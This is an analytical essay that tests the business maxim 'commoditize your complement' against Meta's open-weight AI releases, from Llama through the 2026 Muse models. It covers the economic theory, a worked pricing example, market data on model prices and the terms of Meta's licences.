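# "Commoditize Your Complement" as an Explanation for Open-Weight AI Releases

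## What it means to commoditize a complement

"Commoditize your complement" is a business strategy maxim from the software industry. The idea is that a company sells more of its own product, and can charge more for it, when the product's complements, the things people use alongside it, are cheap and available from many sellers. A company may therefore spend money to make complements cheap, and may even build one itself and give it away. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, popularized the idea in 2002 to explain why large companies were paying people to write free software. Many commentators now use it to explain why some companies, above all Meta with its Llama models, publish AI models that are expensive to train.

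In economics, a complement of a product is something people usually buy or use with it, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cars and petrol are complements, and so are flights to Miami and hotel rooms there. A substitute is something people buy instead of the product, so a fall in its price lowers demand for the product. When beef gets more expensive, farmers sell more chicken.

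Unlike either of these, an input is something a firm uses to make its product and its customers do not buy separately, such as a baker's flour. Cheaper flour lowers every baker's costs, so competition may force bakers to pass most of the saving on to their customers. Cheaper butter, a complement to bread, makes people want more bread even at the same price.

Commoditizing a product means making it interchangeable among many sellers, so that competition pushes its price down towards the commodity price, which is what it costs to make.

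An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer produces through training. The developer of an open-weight model lets other people download the weights and run the model on their own machines, under a licence that may set conditions. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's products or paid service. Many users of open-weight models buy hosted access instead of downloading the weights, which means the model runs on someone else's computers and they usually pay by the amount of text it processes. An open-weight model is thus a substitute for a closed one and a complement of the chips that run it.

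### Spolsky's argument

Spolsky explained his reasoning in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software. Demand for a product rises when the price of its complements falls. A company therefore wants its complements to sell at the commodity price, which is the lowest price sellers can sustain. Spolsky concludes that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." His definition of price includes everything a buyer gives up, including the time it takes to install a product and retrain staff, so software that is free to download can still be expensive.

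Spolsky's best example is the personal computer. IBM built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published the specifications for connecting them, so any manufacturer could sell a compatible memory card or printer. Spolsky reads this as IBM commoditizing add-ins, a complement of the computers it sold. But IBM licensed the PC's operating system, PC-DOS, from Microsoft, which took care not to make the licence exclusive. When Compaq and hundreds of other firms used IBM's documentation to build legal copies of the PC, Microsoft could license the same system to all of them. These firms sold nearly identical machines, so prices and margins kept falling. More people bought PCs, every PC needed an operating system, and Microsoft's sales rose with the market.

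*Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) gives figures for how profits were divided in the PC industry. In 2004 Microsoft and Intel, the main maker of PC processors, together earned over $15 billion, while the three largest PC makers (Dell, HP and IBM) made about $2.5 billion from their PC businesses. IBM had lost more than $1 billion on PCs in 1998 alone. The comparison slightly favors the theory because it sets the net profits of two whole companies against those of three others' PC divisions, but the gap is still very wide.

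IBM is the other relevant case. By 2002 it was spending millions of dollars on open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. Spolsky argues that it did this because it was becoming a consulting company. A business that installs a large software system pays for the software and for people to choose it, set it up and keep it running. If the software gets cheaper, more businesses will want such systems and will have money left for consultants. So IBM had a reason to want cheaper business software, and it could help bring prices down by paying programmers to improve free software. Spolsky says IBM's consulting division was doing very well as a result, but he gives no numbers, and the division may have prospered for other reasons.

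Spolsky admits that some cases fit the rule badly. Netscape, which made an early web browser, gave it away to sell server software and later released the code. The rule doesn't easily explain the release, because Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, was already free and Netscape could not push the price of browsers any lower. Spolsky suggests that Netscape was acting preemptively, since a Microsoft monopoly even over free browsers might have let Microsoft recover the money elsewhere, for instance by raising the price of Windows. But he concedes that this argument is shaky. He thinks it more likely that Netscape's managers did not understand the technology and went along with their developers, whose scheme suited the company by coincidence.

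Sun Microsystems is worse for him. Sun sold computers, so its support for free software made sense. But it also developed Java, a programming language whose programs run on any make of machine, and that made computers more interchangeable, Sun's own included. Spolsky puts it down to anger at Microsoft and asks where Sun expected to sit when the music stopped. (Oracle bought what was left of the company in 2009.)

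These two cases show the limits of the rule. Netscape's conduct matched the strategy, although probably nobody there had planned it, and Sun worked against its own interests while believing it was advancing them. The rule describes what would be profitable, so we cannot use it to infer a company's reasons from the mere fact that it gave something away. Nor does a company that breaks the rule refute it, because Spolsky's claim was only about smart companies.

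A further difficulty applies directly to AI models because they are software. Spolsky thinks software can easily commoditize hardware, but that hardware can commoditize software only with great difficulty. Hard drives he had taken out of IBM computers worked at once in Dells. Yet he would not switch to Mozilla, Netscape's free browser, although it had every feature he wanted, because a keyboard shortcut he was used to did something different there. This is a switching cost, the trouble and expense of moving from one product to another, and as long as it is above zero, the products are not true commodities even if both are free. In business software, it can far exceed the purchase price. The economist Hal Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001), cites a study in which the full cost of installing a company-wide management system was eleven times the price of the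 software. So a free model commoditizes its rivals only to the extent that their customers can switch to it with little trouble or expense.

### Gwern's wider version

In *Laws of Tech* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen turns Spolsky's advice to managers into an account of how whole industries divide their profits. He starts by observing that most products are stacks of layers, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. A smartphone needs a radio, an operating system, applications and websites worth visiting. The buyer pays for the whole product, and the makers of the layers have to split the money.

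Very little determines the split in advance, except that the total price cannot exceed what the phone is worth to its buyer and no supplier can keep selling below cost. Within those limits, Gwern argues, the split depends on who holds a chokepoint, a layer that one firm controls and everyone else has to pay to use. A firm with a chokepoint wants to hold the only one, so it encourages as much competition as possible in the layers above and below its own. That competition pushes prices in those layers down to cost, which makes the finished product cheaper and increases its sales. It also keeps any firm in those layers from growing strong enough to set up its own chokepoint.

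That last step is Gwern's main addition. Spolsky values a cheap complement because it brings in customers. Gwern also sees it as insurance, which a company may pay for without expecting any extra sales, to stop somebody else from owning the layer. He quotes an example from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond's 1999 book on open source. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free software for putting graphics on the screen, to reset the competition. Its strategists feared that Sun would establish its own graphics standard and lock up the workstation market. With a free standard in place, manufacturers had to compete on hardware, where DEC was strong. This is better evidence than the Netscape story because DEC's people stated their aim at the time.

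The usual alternative is vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers. Gwern thinks commoditizing is often the better choice. Integration takes a lot of capital and may need tolerant antitrust authorities, and the company must compete with nimbler specialists at every layer. Releasing software or a patent can cost much less. A company can commoditize one layer at a time and stay fairly small, and the industry still looks competitive.

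Commoditizing a complement has a drawback that Gwern mentions only in a footnote. If everyone in the neighbouring layers earns almost nothing, there may be no one to pay for developing the better components that the dominant firm will want in a few years. He notes that Apple has had to lend large sums to its hardware suppliers, not always successfully. *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, by the economists Joseph Farrell and Michael Katz, formally examines the same problem, in which a monopolist over one component may squeeze the competing suppliers of the other so hard that it weakens or destroys their incentive to innovate. This should matter more for layers that are expensive to renew, as AI models are.

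Openness can also be temporary. In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, let other companies use the game's core rules under an open licence. Ryan Dancey, the executive behind the move, argued that this would help the game beat its rivals and sell more of the expensive rulebook. The game flourished, and in late 2022 the company tried to tighten the terms. Other publishers threatened to abandon its material and to defend the old licence in court, and the company backed down. IBM had earlier tried something similar with the PC, introducing a patented internal connection called Micro Channel that makers of compatible machines and add-on cards would have had to pay to use, but that attempt also failed.

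The idea is older than Spolsky's and Gwern's essays. Gwern notes that Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian discussed it at length in *Information Rules* (1998), and thinks Spolsky probably picked it up there, though Spolsky does not cite them. Varian's 2001 survey already used the word, listing "Commoditize" as one of several ways to get the maker of a complement to cut its price, along with buying the company or agreeing to share revenue. His example is a Microsoft laboratory that held hardware manufacturers to a common standard so that they would compete on price.

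Gwern's essay is dated 2018, but he has kept adding to it, and its passages on AI mention Llama, GPT-4 and events of 2024. In those passages he applies the theory to releases that had already happened, so they do not count as successful predictions.

### A worked example

How much is a free complement worth? The arithmetic goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined one company with all the copper and another with all the zinc, selling to makers of brass. Suppose that people use products A and B one to one, that neither costs anything to make, and that the number of pairs sold is

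Q = 100 − (pA + pB)

where pA and pB are the two prices. A's owner earns pA × (100 − pA − pB). Whatever B costs, the best price for A is half of what remains, (100 − pB) / 2, and B's owner reasons the same way about A. Both conditions hold together when each price is 33.3. A pair then costs 66.7, buyers take 33.3 pairs, and each company earns 1,111.

If B becomes free, A's owner charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500. That is 1,389 more than when B had a price, so 1,389 is the most A's owner would pay to make B free. The table also shows the case where one company owns both products. Buyers' surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

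| | Price of a pair | Pairs sold | Profit of A's owner | Profit of B's owner | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 556 |
| B is free | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | none | 1,250 |
| One company owns both | 50 | 50 | 2,500 (from both products) | – | 1,250 |

Two separate monopolists that sell complements, such as the copper and zinc used to make brass, earn less in total than they would if both charged less. Varian explains that if the copper company cut its price, brass makers would also buy more zinc, but the zinc company would get the profit on that zinc. The copper company therefore doesn't cut its price far enough, and neither does the zinc company, for the same reason.

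Owning both products earns 2,500, the same as A's owner earns when B is free. B's owner will not sell the business for less than the 1,111 it earns, so if A's owner can produce a free equivalent of B for less than that, doing so is more profitable than buying the company. This is the arithmetic behind Gwern's contrast with vertical integration. Chen and Nalebuff (2006), in *One-Way Essential Complements*, reach a similar result in a more realistic setting, where A is useful alone and B is optional, as a browser is to Windows. A company that owned both would choose to give B away as long as B costs nothing to produce and is worth little compared with A. The owner of A can therefore collect the full profit of owning both by releasing a free rival to B, as Microsoft did to Netscape, and will never pay more for B's maker than the rival would cost.

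In their model, a company with both products does best to give B away only if B costs nothing to produce and the most that any buyer would pay for it is no more than two-thirds of the most that any buyer would pay for A. Above that threshold, the company earns more by charging for B, although giving it away earns nearly as much until B is worth about as much as A. If B costs something to produce, the company never sells it below that cost.

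The gain also depends on B's previous price. If competition had already brought it down to 10, A's owner would already earn 2,025, and making B free would add only 475. If B was already free, another free version adds nothing. Netscape had this problem, and according to Spolsky, so did Microsoft with the Xbox. Microsoft built the console from ordinary PC parts and expected them to get cheaper every year, but competition had already pushed their prices close to as low as they could go. Anyone who explains a free product this way has to say what buyers would otherwise have paid.

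The example also assumes that a free B is as good as the one it replaces. With Microsoft, Intel and AMD in mind, Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues studied a monopolist whose complement comes from two suppliers, one better than the other. Competition between the suppliers helps the monopolist when their products are close in quality. When the quality gap is large, competition can hurt the monopolist if it also counts on large later sales to the same customers. It then keeps its own price very low to win them, which lets the better supplier charge more. *On the commoditization of complementary markets* (Tyagi, 2025) likewise finds no general rule. In its model, the effect depends on how much buyers differ in what they will pay for quality, and on whether commoditization lowers the costs that go into quality or other costs.

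Buyers also gain in the example, where their share of the value created more than doubles, from 556 to 1,250. Gwern writes that the dominant firm can divert to itself "the majority of the consumer surplus", which is the economist's term for the buyers' share. A's owner does get two-thirds of the total value, up from 40 per cent, while B's owner loses its entire 1,111. Gwern's claim therefore holds for the total value but not for the buyers' share. The example covers only one round of pricing, though, and Gwern worries more about later rounds, when the companies in the free layer have no profits to fund a challenge.

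## How the principle is used to explain Meta's Llama releases

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and earned about 98 per cent of its 2023 revenue from advertising. It released the first Llama model for research use in February 2023. From that July most businesses could use Llama 2 without paying, and in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 together with Meta AI, a chatbot that runs on it. The explanation that commentators draw from Spolsky and Gwern goes roughly like this:

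1. Meta sells advertising, so it can do without income from models.
2. It publishes Llama, and many companies offer hosted access to it.
3. These companies compete on price, so model access gets cheaper, and sellers of closed models may have to charge less too.
4. With cheap models, people make more videos, adverts and applications. Some of this reaches Meta's services and holds people's attention, which Meta sells to advertisers.
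5. No rival can make Meta pay dearly for models, or tell it what it may build with them.

Extra content is a reason of Spolsky's kind, and protection from a powerful supplier is one of Gwern's.

Few commentators argue for the whole chain of reasoning. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* counts Meta among the companies that sell advertising around services that AI improves, and observes that such companies publish far more than those that sell access to models directly, such as OpenAI. Robison's *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023) quotes Andrew Cornwall, a Forrester analyst, who thought a free and capable model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton compared Llama to the free online document software that Google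 used to compete with Microsoft Office. Cornwall and Newton are both talking about weakening a competitor. The idea that cheap models would fill Meta's services with content gets much less attention.

The first two steps in the argument are easy to confirm. Meta has no cloud computing business, and CJR points out that it therefore had an interest in getting companies like Amazon and Google to run Llama for customers. Both did, along with Microsoft, Databricks, Groq and others.

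### Prices and use of open models

Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on prices. They collected prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. They estimate that it handles just under 1 per cent of the market. Weighted by use, closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a word), while open models averaged $0.23, or 87 per cent less.

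Competition among hosts is a plausible cause. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. Among open models, those with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price is −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, because small models are cheap to run and more companies can host them.

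Nagle and Yue do not separate the effect of open weights from the general fall in AI costs. They compare models over a single summer, when prices within each model family hardly changed, so they have no before-and-after comparison. They think open models probably hold down the price of closed ones, but they do not measure this and cannot rule out other explanations, such as predatory pricing. A better test would check whether closed models get cheaper soon after someone releases an open model of similar quality.

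One of their calculations does give a rough idea of how much money open models saved their users. It estimates what those users would have paid if they had needed to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending across the whole market in 2025 would have risen by only 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, or $350 million to $1.23 billion, because open models had few users and many of them had a cheap closed alternative. In the worked example, too, making B free added much less if B was already cheap. However, the calculation holds the prices of closed models fixed, so it leaves out the effect on rivals that matters most to the explanation.

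Customers were also slow to switch. Closed models had about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and 96 per cent of the revenue, although open models scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of graduate-level science and usually caught up with the best closed models within three to six months. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were still used 63 to 88 per cent less. They suggest several reasons, including trust in established brands, worries about foreign models, qualities that the tests miss, and switching costs, which kept Spolsky from using Mozilla. Customers would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025 if everyone using a closed model had moved to an open one that was both better and cheaper, where one existed. If models were true commodities, very few customers would have passed up such savings.

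Open models have since gained market share. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz finds that they account for 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed. Their share of spending must be much smaller, about a quarter if they were still as cheap relative to closed models as in 2025. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models quickly, so other customers have probably moved to open models less. It is hard to say how much Llama contributed to this growth, since by 2025 the most powerful open models came mainly from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

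The newsletter Interconnects predicts that the leading closed developers will remain a small group of very valuable companies, while revenue from open models will be spread across many firms. In that case, competition would commoditize the models just behind the best, but not the best themselves. This would still help Meta if second-best models were good enough for its purposes.

### The reasons Zuckerberg gave

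Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the April 2023 earnings call that Meta, unlike some other companies, was not selling a cloud service and so had no need to keep its basic software to itself. He said that if the industry standardized on Meta's tools, Meta would benefit from everyone else's improvements. When Llama 2 came out in July, Confino reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (2023) that Meta expected outside developers to find problems its own teams could then fix. On the February 2024 call, Zuckerberg added that openness helped with recruitment because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. He also said that Meta's products would still be distinctive because of its data and the work it takes to turn a model into a product.

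Mark Zuckerberg gave his fullest explanation in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that selling access to models is not Meta's business, so publishing them does not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. He also wanted to prevent competitors from locking Meta into a closed system and restricting what it built. He had Apple in mind, and CJR reports that he complained about it taxing developers, applying arbitrary rules and blocking new products.

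In *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?*, the blogger Matt Rickard lists seven motives for a company to release software: hiring, marketing, selling a complement, offering a free tier that leads to a paid one, reducing a competitor's moat (whatever protects its profits), goodwill, and influence over standards. Most of Zuckerberg's reasons fit this list.

| Zuckerberg's reason | Nearest motive on Rickard's list | Does it fit the principle? |
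|---|---|---|
| No competitor should control the models Meta needs | Reducing a competitor's moat | Yes, in Gwern's version |
| The industry should standardize on Meta's tools | Standards | Partly, if a shared standard keeps a rival from owning the layer |
| Outsiders improve the tools and lower their cost | None | No, this makes an input cheaper |
| Openness attracts researchers | Hiring | No |
| Open models are safer and benefit more people | Goodwill | No |
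| Publishing does not undercut Meta's revenue | None | It is not a motive, but it makes publishing cheap |

Zuckerberg's public statements best fit the motive of insurance against a powerful supplier, which was also DEC's reason for funding the X Window System. They don't include Spolsky's own argument, that a cheap complement brings in more business. But they may not give all his reasons, because he had investors to reassure. In April 2024, news that Meta would keep spending heavily on AI helped cut its market value by more than $200 billion in a day. He also would have had little to gain from saying so if he meant to ruin OpenAI's margins.

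Rickard was unsure what Llama was meant to complement and offered four guesses: AI features in Meta's apps, specially designed hardware, PyTorch (Meta's software for building models) and some future paid service. Meta gives PyTorch away and does not sell AI hardware to other companies, which leaves the apps and the paid service. The paid service became more likely in April 2025, when Meta previewed its own interface for developers to use Llama (Huang, *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?*, 2025). But a free model that leads customers to a paid version is a free sample, which Rickard lists under a different heading.

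Rickard also lists four reasons for publishing a model in particular, but only recruitment clearly suits Meta. The others apply to companies that sell hardware or cloud capacity, that lack the resources to exploit their own data, or that have made a breakthrough but have no way to reach customers, whereas Meta already had billions of users.

### Licence terms and revenue sharing

Meta didn't let everyone use Llama on the same terms, as it should have if it only wanted models to be as cheap as possible. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company whose services had more than 700 million users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. Robison noted that this seemed to shut out Snapchat, with 750 million users, as well as TikTok and the Chinese app WeChat. Rajesh Kandaswamy of the research firm Gartner read the clause as a way to keep big competitors from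 benefiting. A second term banned everyone from using Llama or its output to improve any other large language model.

The threshold exempted almost every company, and because it applied only to user numbers at the time of release, a start-up that later grew past it would have kept its rights. So the clause could hardly stop most hosts from competing. It did apply to the largest cloud companies, and Zuckerberg said on the July 2023 earnings call that Meta intended this. He thought Meta should get part of the revenue if Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama, though he did not expect large sums in the near term.

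Evidence of such payments emerged in a lawsuit that a group of writers brought against Meta for training Llama on pirated books. The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* describes a court filing, unredacted in March 2025, according to which Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that companies earn by hosting Llama. The filing does not identify the companies that pay. Such a charge works against commoditization because it raises the lowest price a host can set without losing money. If Meta took 10 per cent of revenue, a host that spent 90 cents on running the model would have to charge at least a dollar to break even.

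The hosts' payments were probably small for Meta. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that Meta expected $2 billion to $3 billion in total revenue from generative AI in 2025, less than 2 per cent of its revenue from all sources in 2024. The hosts' payments can only have been part of that. Over the following ten years, however, Meta expected generative AI revenue of between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion.

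In June 2024, Meta forecast more than $2 billion in AI revenue for 2025, according to unsealed briefs that the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World summarized in *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025). A month later, Zuckerberg wrote that selling model access was not Meta's business. The forecast is compatible with his statement if most of the money was to come from advertising or Meta's own AI products. In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), lawyers for the authors suing Meta called its models part of "a calculated bet" on huge profits, to show that Meta's use of the books was commercial. They may well be right, but this does not count against the principle, which is about giving things away for profit.

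Meta later dropped these restrictions for at least one model, Muse Glimmer. Willison (2026) welcomed its release under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on the number of users.

### Why publish a model that Meta could keep to itself?

Llama is an input to Meta's products, which is a serious problem for the explanation. In the worked example, A's owner gained 1,389 from a free B because its customers no longer had to pay somebody else for B. But nobody was paying for a language model in order to use Facebook. Once Meta has trained Llama, it can run Meta AI on it whether or not anyone else has the weights. Giving the weights to competitors doesn't increase demand for Meta's own products, and may well reduce it. The 700-million-user clause suggests that Meta saw this danger.

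Training the model and publishing it are separate decisions. Let V be what the model is worth to Meta in its own products, T the cost of training it, G what Meta gains by publishing it, and L what Meta loses, for instance by helping competitors. Once the model exists, Meta has spent T either way, so it should publish if

G > L

A company should train a model it plans to keep private if V > T, and a model it plans to publish if V + G − L > T.

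If V was larger than T, Meta would have trained Llama anyway, and a small net gain from publishing it was enough to justify doing so. The high cost of training therefore doesn't by itself make the releases puzzling. The ten-year forecast suggests that Meta expected V to be very large, although that figure covers all of its generative AI. Zuckerberg's claim that publishing does not undercut Meta's revenue implies that L is small. If he is right, better recruitment alone might explain the releases, without the principle.

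For developers in general, L may not be small. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. The short-term benefits were less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must have had longer-term aims. Setting a standard would be such an aim, as would keeping a rival from controlling the layer. Which of these motivated Meta can't be identified from an estimate for the whole field.

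Defenders of the explanation have four possible replies to the input problem. One is that Llama becomes a complement when other people use it to make things that end up on Instagram or Facebook. This is true, but it supports the explanation only weakly. Meta can offer its users and advertisers free AI tools inside its own apps, as it does with Meta AI, without publishing any weights. Publishing adds only the content that people make with Llama outside Meta's apps and would not have made with another cheap model. Part of that content will go to YouTube or TikTok. Without some measurement of how much is left for Meta, this is the weakest step in the argument.

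A more convincing explanation is that publishing Llama weakens Meta's rivals. Rickard argues that Llama 2 hurt Google and OpenAI, which had proprietary models to protect, and companies that, unlike Meta, still had to build an audience. This argument works even if Llama is only an input for Meta, because Llama is a substitute for what the rivals sell. The damage seems to have been limited in 2025, when closed models accounted for 96 per cent of revenue on OpenRouter, though that figure leaves out chatbot subscriptions.

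A company can also hurt its own business by making models cheap. Gwern warns that AI will stop being a complement of Google's search business and become a substitute once chatbots answer people's questions directly and nobody sees the adverts. Meta has a milder version of the problem, since people talking to a chatbot aren't looking at Instagram.

Meta could have avoided depending on OpenAI for models by building Llama and keeping it private. In his letter, Zuckerberg argued that if Meta were the only company using Llama, nobody else would develop tools and chips to suit it, and it would do no better than the closed versions of Unix, an older operating system that lost out to the free Linux. On this view, a private model protects Meta today but may fall behind an industry that has settled on something else. That is a good reason to publish, provided outsiders contribute.

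The remaining argument is that outsiders do improve Llama, and that their work makes Meta's own tools cheaper. Here it helps that Llama is an input, since Meta saves money every time it runs the model. Meta had done this before with its data-centre designs, which it published through the Open Compute Project. Zuckerberg says it saved billions of dollars as suppliers standardized on them. In a memo leaked in 2023, a Google engineer called Meta the one clear winner from the first Llama, because outsiders were improving it for free. Nagle and Yue describe hosts working hard to run open models more efficiently, and much of the hosts' software builds on shared open-source programs such as vLLM. But hosts compete through the improvements they add, so they have reason to keep those private. Meta could also use vLLM with a private model, so only shared improvements that would not otherwise have happened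 count as a benefit of publishing Llama. There were probably more of these in 2023, when developers had few good open models to work on, than two years later. Eric Raymond treats this kind of benefit separately in the book from which Gwern takes the DEC story. He calls it cost-sharing, and his example is the Apache web server, which companies developed together because each of them needed a web server.

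## What Meta's turn to closed models and back shows

After mid-2025, Meta went more than a year without publishing a new model, began selling access to closed ones, and then published two open models within ten weeks. These changes can test the explanation. Two predictions follow from weighing what Meta gains by publishing a model (G) against what it loses (L).

The first prediction is that Meta should publish freely while it sells no access to models, and should hold back or attach conditions once it starts selling access, because a free copy then competes with something it sells and L rises. The second is that Meta should have less reason to publish once other companies' free models are good. A complement that is already free can't get any cheaper, and good free models protect Meta from having to depend on a closed supplier, so G falls. Such predictions are easy to derive after the event,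 so a match counts for less than a successful forecast would.

### The turn to closed models

The first sign of change came on 30 July 2025, in Zuckerberg's letter "Personal Superintelligence". He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* treats the wording as significant because he had until then presented open models as what set Meta apart. The first prediction does not explain the letter, because Meta did not yet charge developers for its models. The second could, because the good free models it requires were already available from China. Zuckerberg may also simply have meant what he wrote about safety.

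On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls this a clean break with Llama, which had received a middling response. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta was already running a private trial of developer access and preparing to compete for business customers. This supports the first prediction, since Meta closed its models as it prepared to sell them.

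The explanation derives a company's releases from its products, so it doesn't account for Meta's decision to sell models. Meta changed its products and its release policy at about the same time, and the two changes may have had a common cause. A company that can charge for a strong model may as well give away a middling one that would earn little. On that view, Llama was free because it could not have earned much. Zuckerberg said on the day of the release that the Muse family would include open models, so Meta had not given up releasing open models altogether.

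Meta began selling developers hosted access to its models in July 2026, with Muse Spark 1.1 and the Meta Model API. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes this as the company's first paid access to its models. Meta charged $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million of output, for a model that tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese GLM-5.2 on a broad index of tests. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had written that selling access was not Meta's business. When Meta did begin selling it, the company kept the weights closed, as the first prediction requires. The low price is harder to interpret. Meta may have wanted to lower the price of models in general, but any newcomer without customers has reason to start with low prices.

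Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, 27 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, although it had published no new open model in the meantime. If free models had helped that business much, a paid service that had not yet opened to the public should hardly have been enough to stop Meta publishing them. Either Meta expected model sales to become very large, or publishing open models had never done much for its advertising.

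### A small open model and a long essay

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. Meta trained it on data generated by the Muse Spark models. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta compressed it to under 20 gigabytes so that it would run on a personal computer with one graphics card. Hugging Face (2026) recommends it for work that people want to keep on their own machines, such as analyzing private documents.

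A model like Glimmer probably takes few customers away from Muse Spark, so Meta could afford to give it away without conditions. The first prediction holds if it is narrowed to allow for a company that sells its best models but publishes a weaker one. The evidence fits the second prediction less well, because developers already had free models that were about as good. By Meta's own account, Glimmer beat Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, both open models of similar size, on only half of about two dozen tests.

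Zuckerberg gave his reasons the same day in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that the best protection against powerful AI is a balance of power in which many people and companies have such AI and check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also wants the United States and its allies to lead in open models, and asks the US government to ease restrictions on training data and protect distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

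His 2024 letter explained in detail how openness served Meta's business. The new essay says little about this, and PPC Land found that it never uses the word "advertising". This is weak evidence against the explanation, because an essay aimed at policymakers is unlikely to discuss commercial motives. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests other motives: Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument for government support.

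The gap may simply reflect the time a new team needs to build models. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that Meta would resume publishing now that its Superintelligence Labs were "up and running". But this can't fully explain the gap, because the team had Muse Spark in April and kept it closed.

### The Muse Spark Open licence

OpenRouter lists Muse Wonder, Meta's large closed model for long and complex tasks, from 12 October. Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, which it had released in August, and gave it extra safety training.

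When Meta promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2, it was the most advanced model the company sold. By October Meta was also selling Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so the model it gave away was no longer its best, consistent with the first prediction. But the gap between 1.2 and 1.3 was modest. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* reports Meta's internal finding that 1.3 needed about 25 per cent fewer tokens. Meta was therefore publishing something close to a product it charged for, which under the first prediction it should do only with conditions attached.

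Under the new Muse Model License, developers can adapt the model or ship it in their own software for free. But a company that sells hosted access to it and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over a 12-month period needs a separate agreement with Meta. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

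If Meta charges hosts for the separate agreement, the fee limits price competition among them, as Meta's share of their Llama revenue did. Suppose customers send three input tokens for every output token, so that Meta's price for Muse Spark averages $2 per million tokens, and that running the model costs $1.20. Without a fee, competition among hosts would push the price towards $1.20, and Meta would have to follow or lose customers. If the agreement costs each host 80 cents per million tokens, no host with the same running costs can sell below $2 without losing money, and Meta earns 80 cents per million tokens whether the customer buys from a host or from Meta.

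The $1.20 and the 80 cents are invented, and Meta may charge much less or nothing. But it can charge, because hosts above the threshold need its consent to sell the model. Smaller hosts owe nothing and could sell at $1.20 until they passed the $20 million threshold. The clause applies to the sellers most able to bring the market price down. Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users had exempted almost all of those sellers.

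The first prices look like those of a closed model. The day after the launch, Baseten, Fireworks, Modal, Nebius and Together all charged exactly what Meta charged for Muse Spark 1.3, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, and the average again assumes three input tokens for every output token.

| Model | Seller | Input | Output | Average |
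|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 4.00 | 20.00 | 8.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 1.25 | 4.25 | 2.00 |
| Muse Spark Open | Five other hosts | 1.25 | 4.25 | 2.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | Meta | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Nagle and Yue found the same uniform pricing in 2025 among the services offering Claude Sonnet 4. But the hosts' prices here are list prices from a single day. The hosts may have copied Meta's price at first and cut it later, and customers may have negotiated lower ones.

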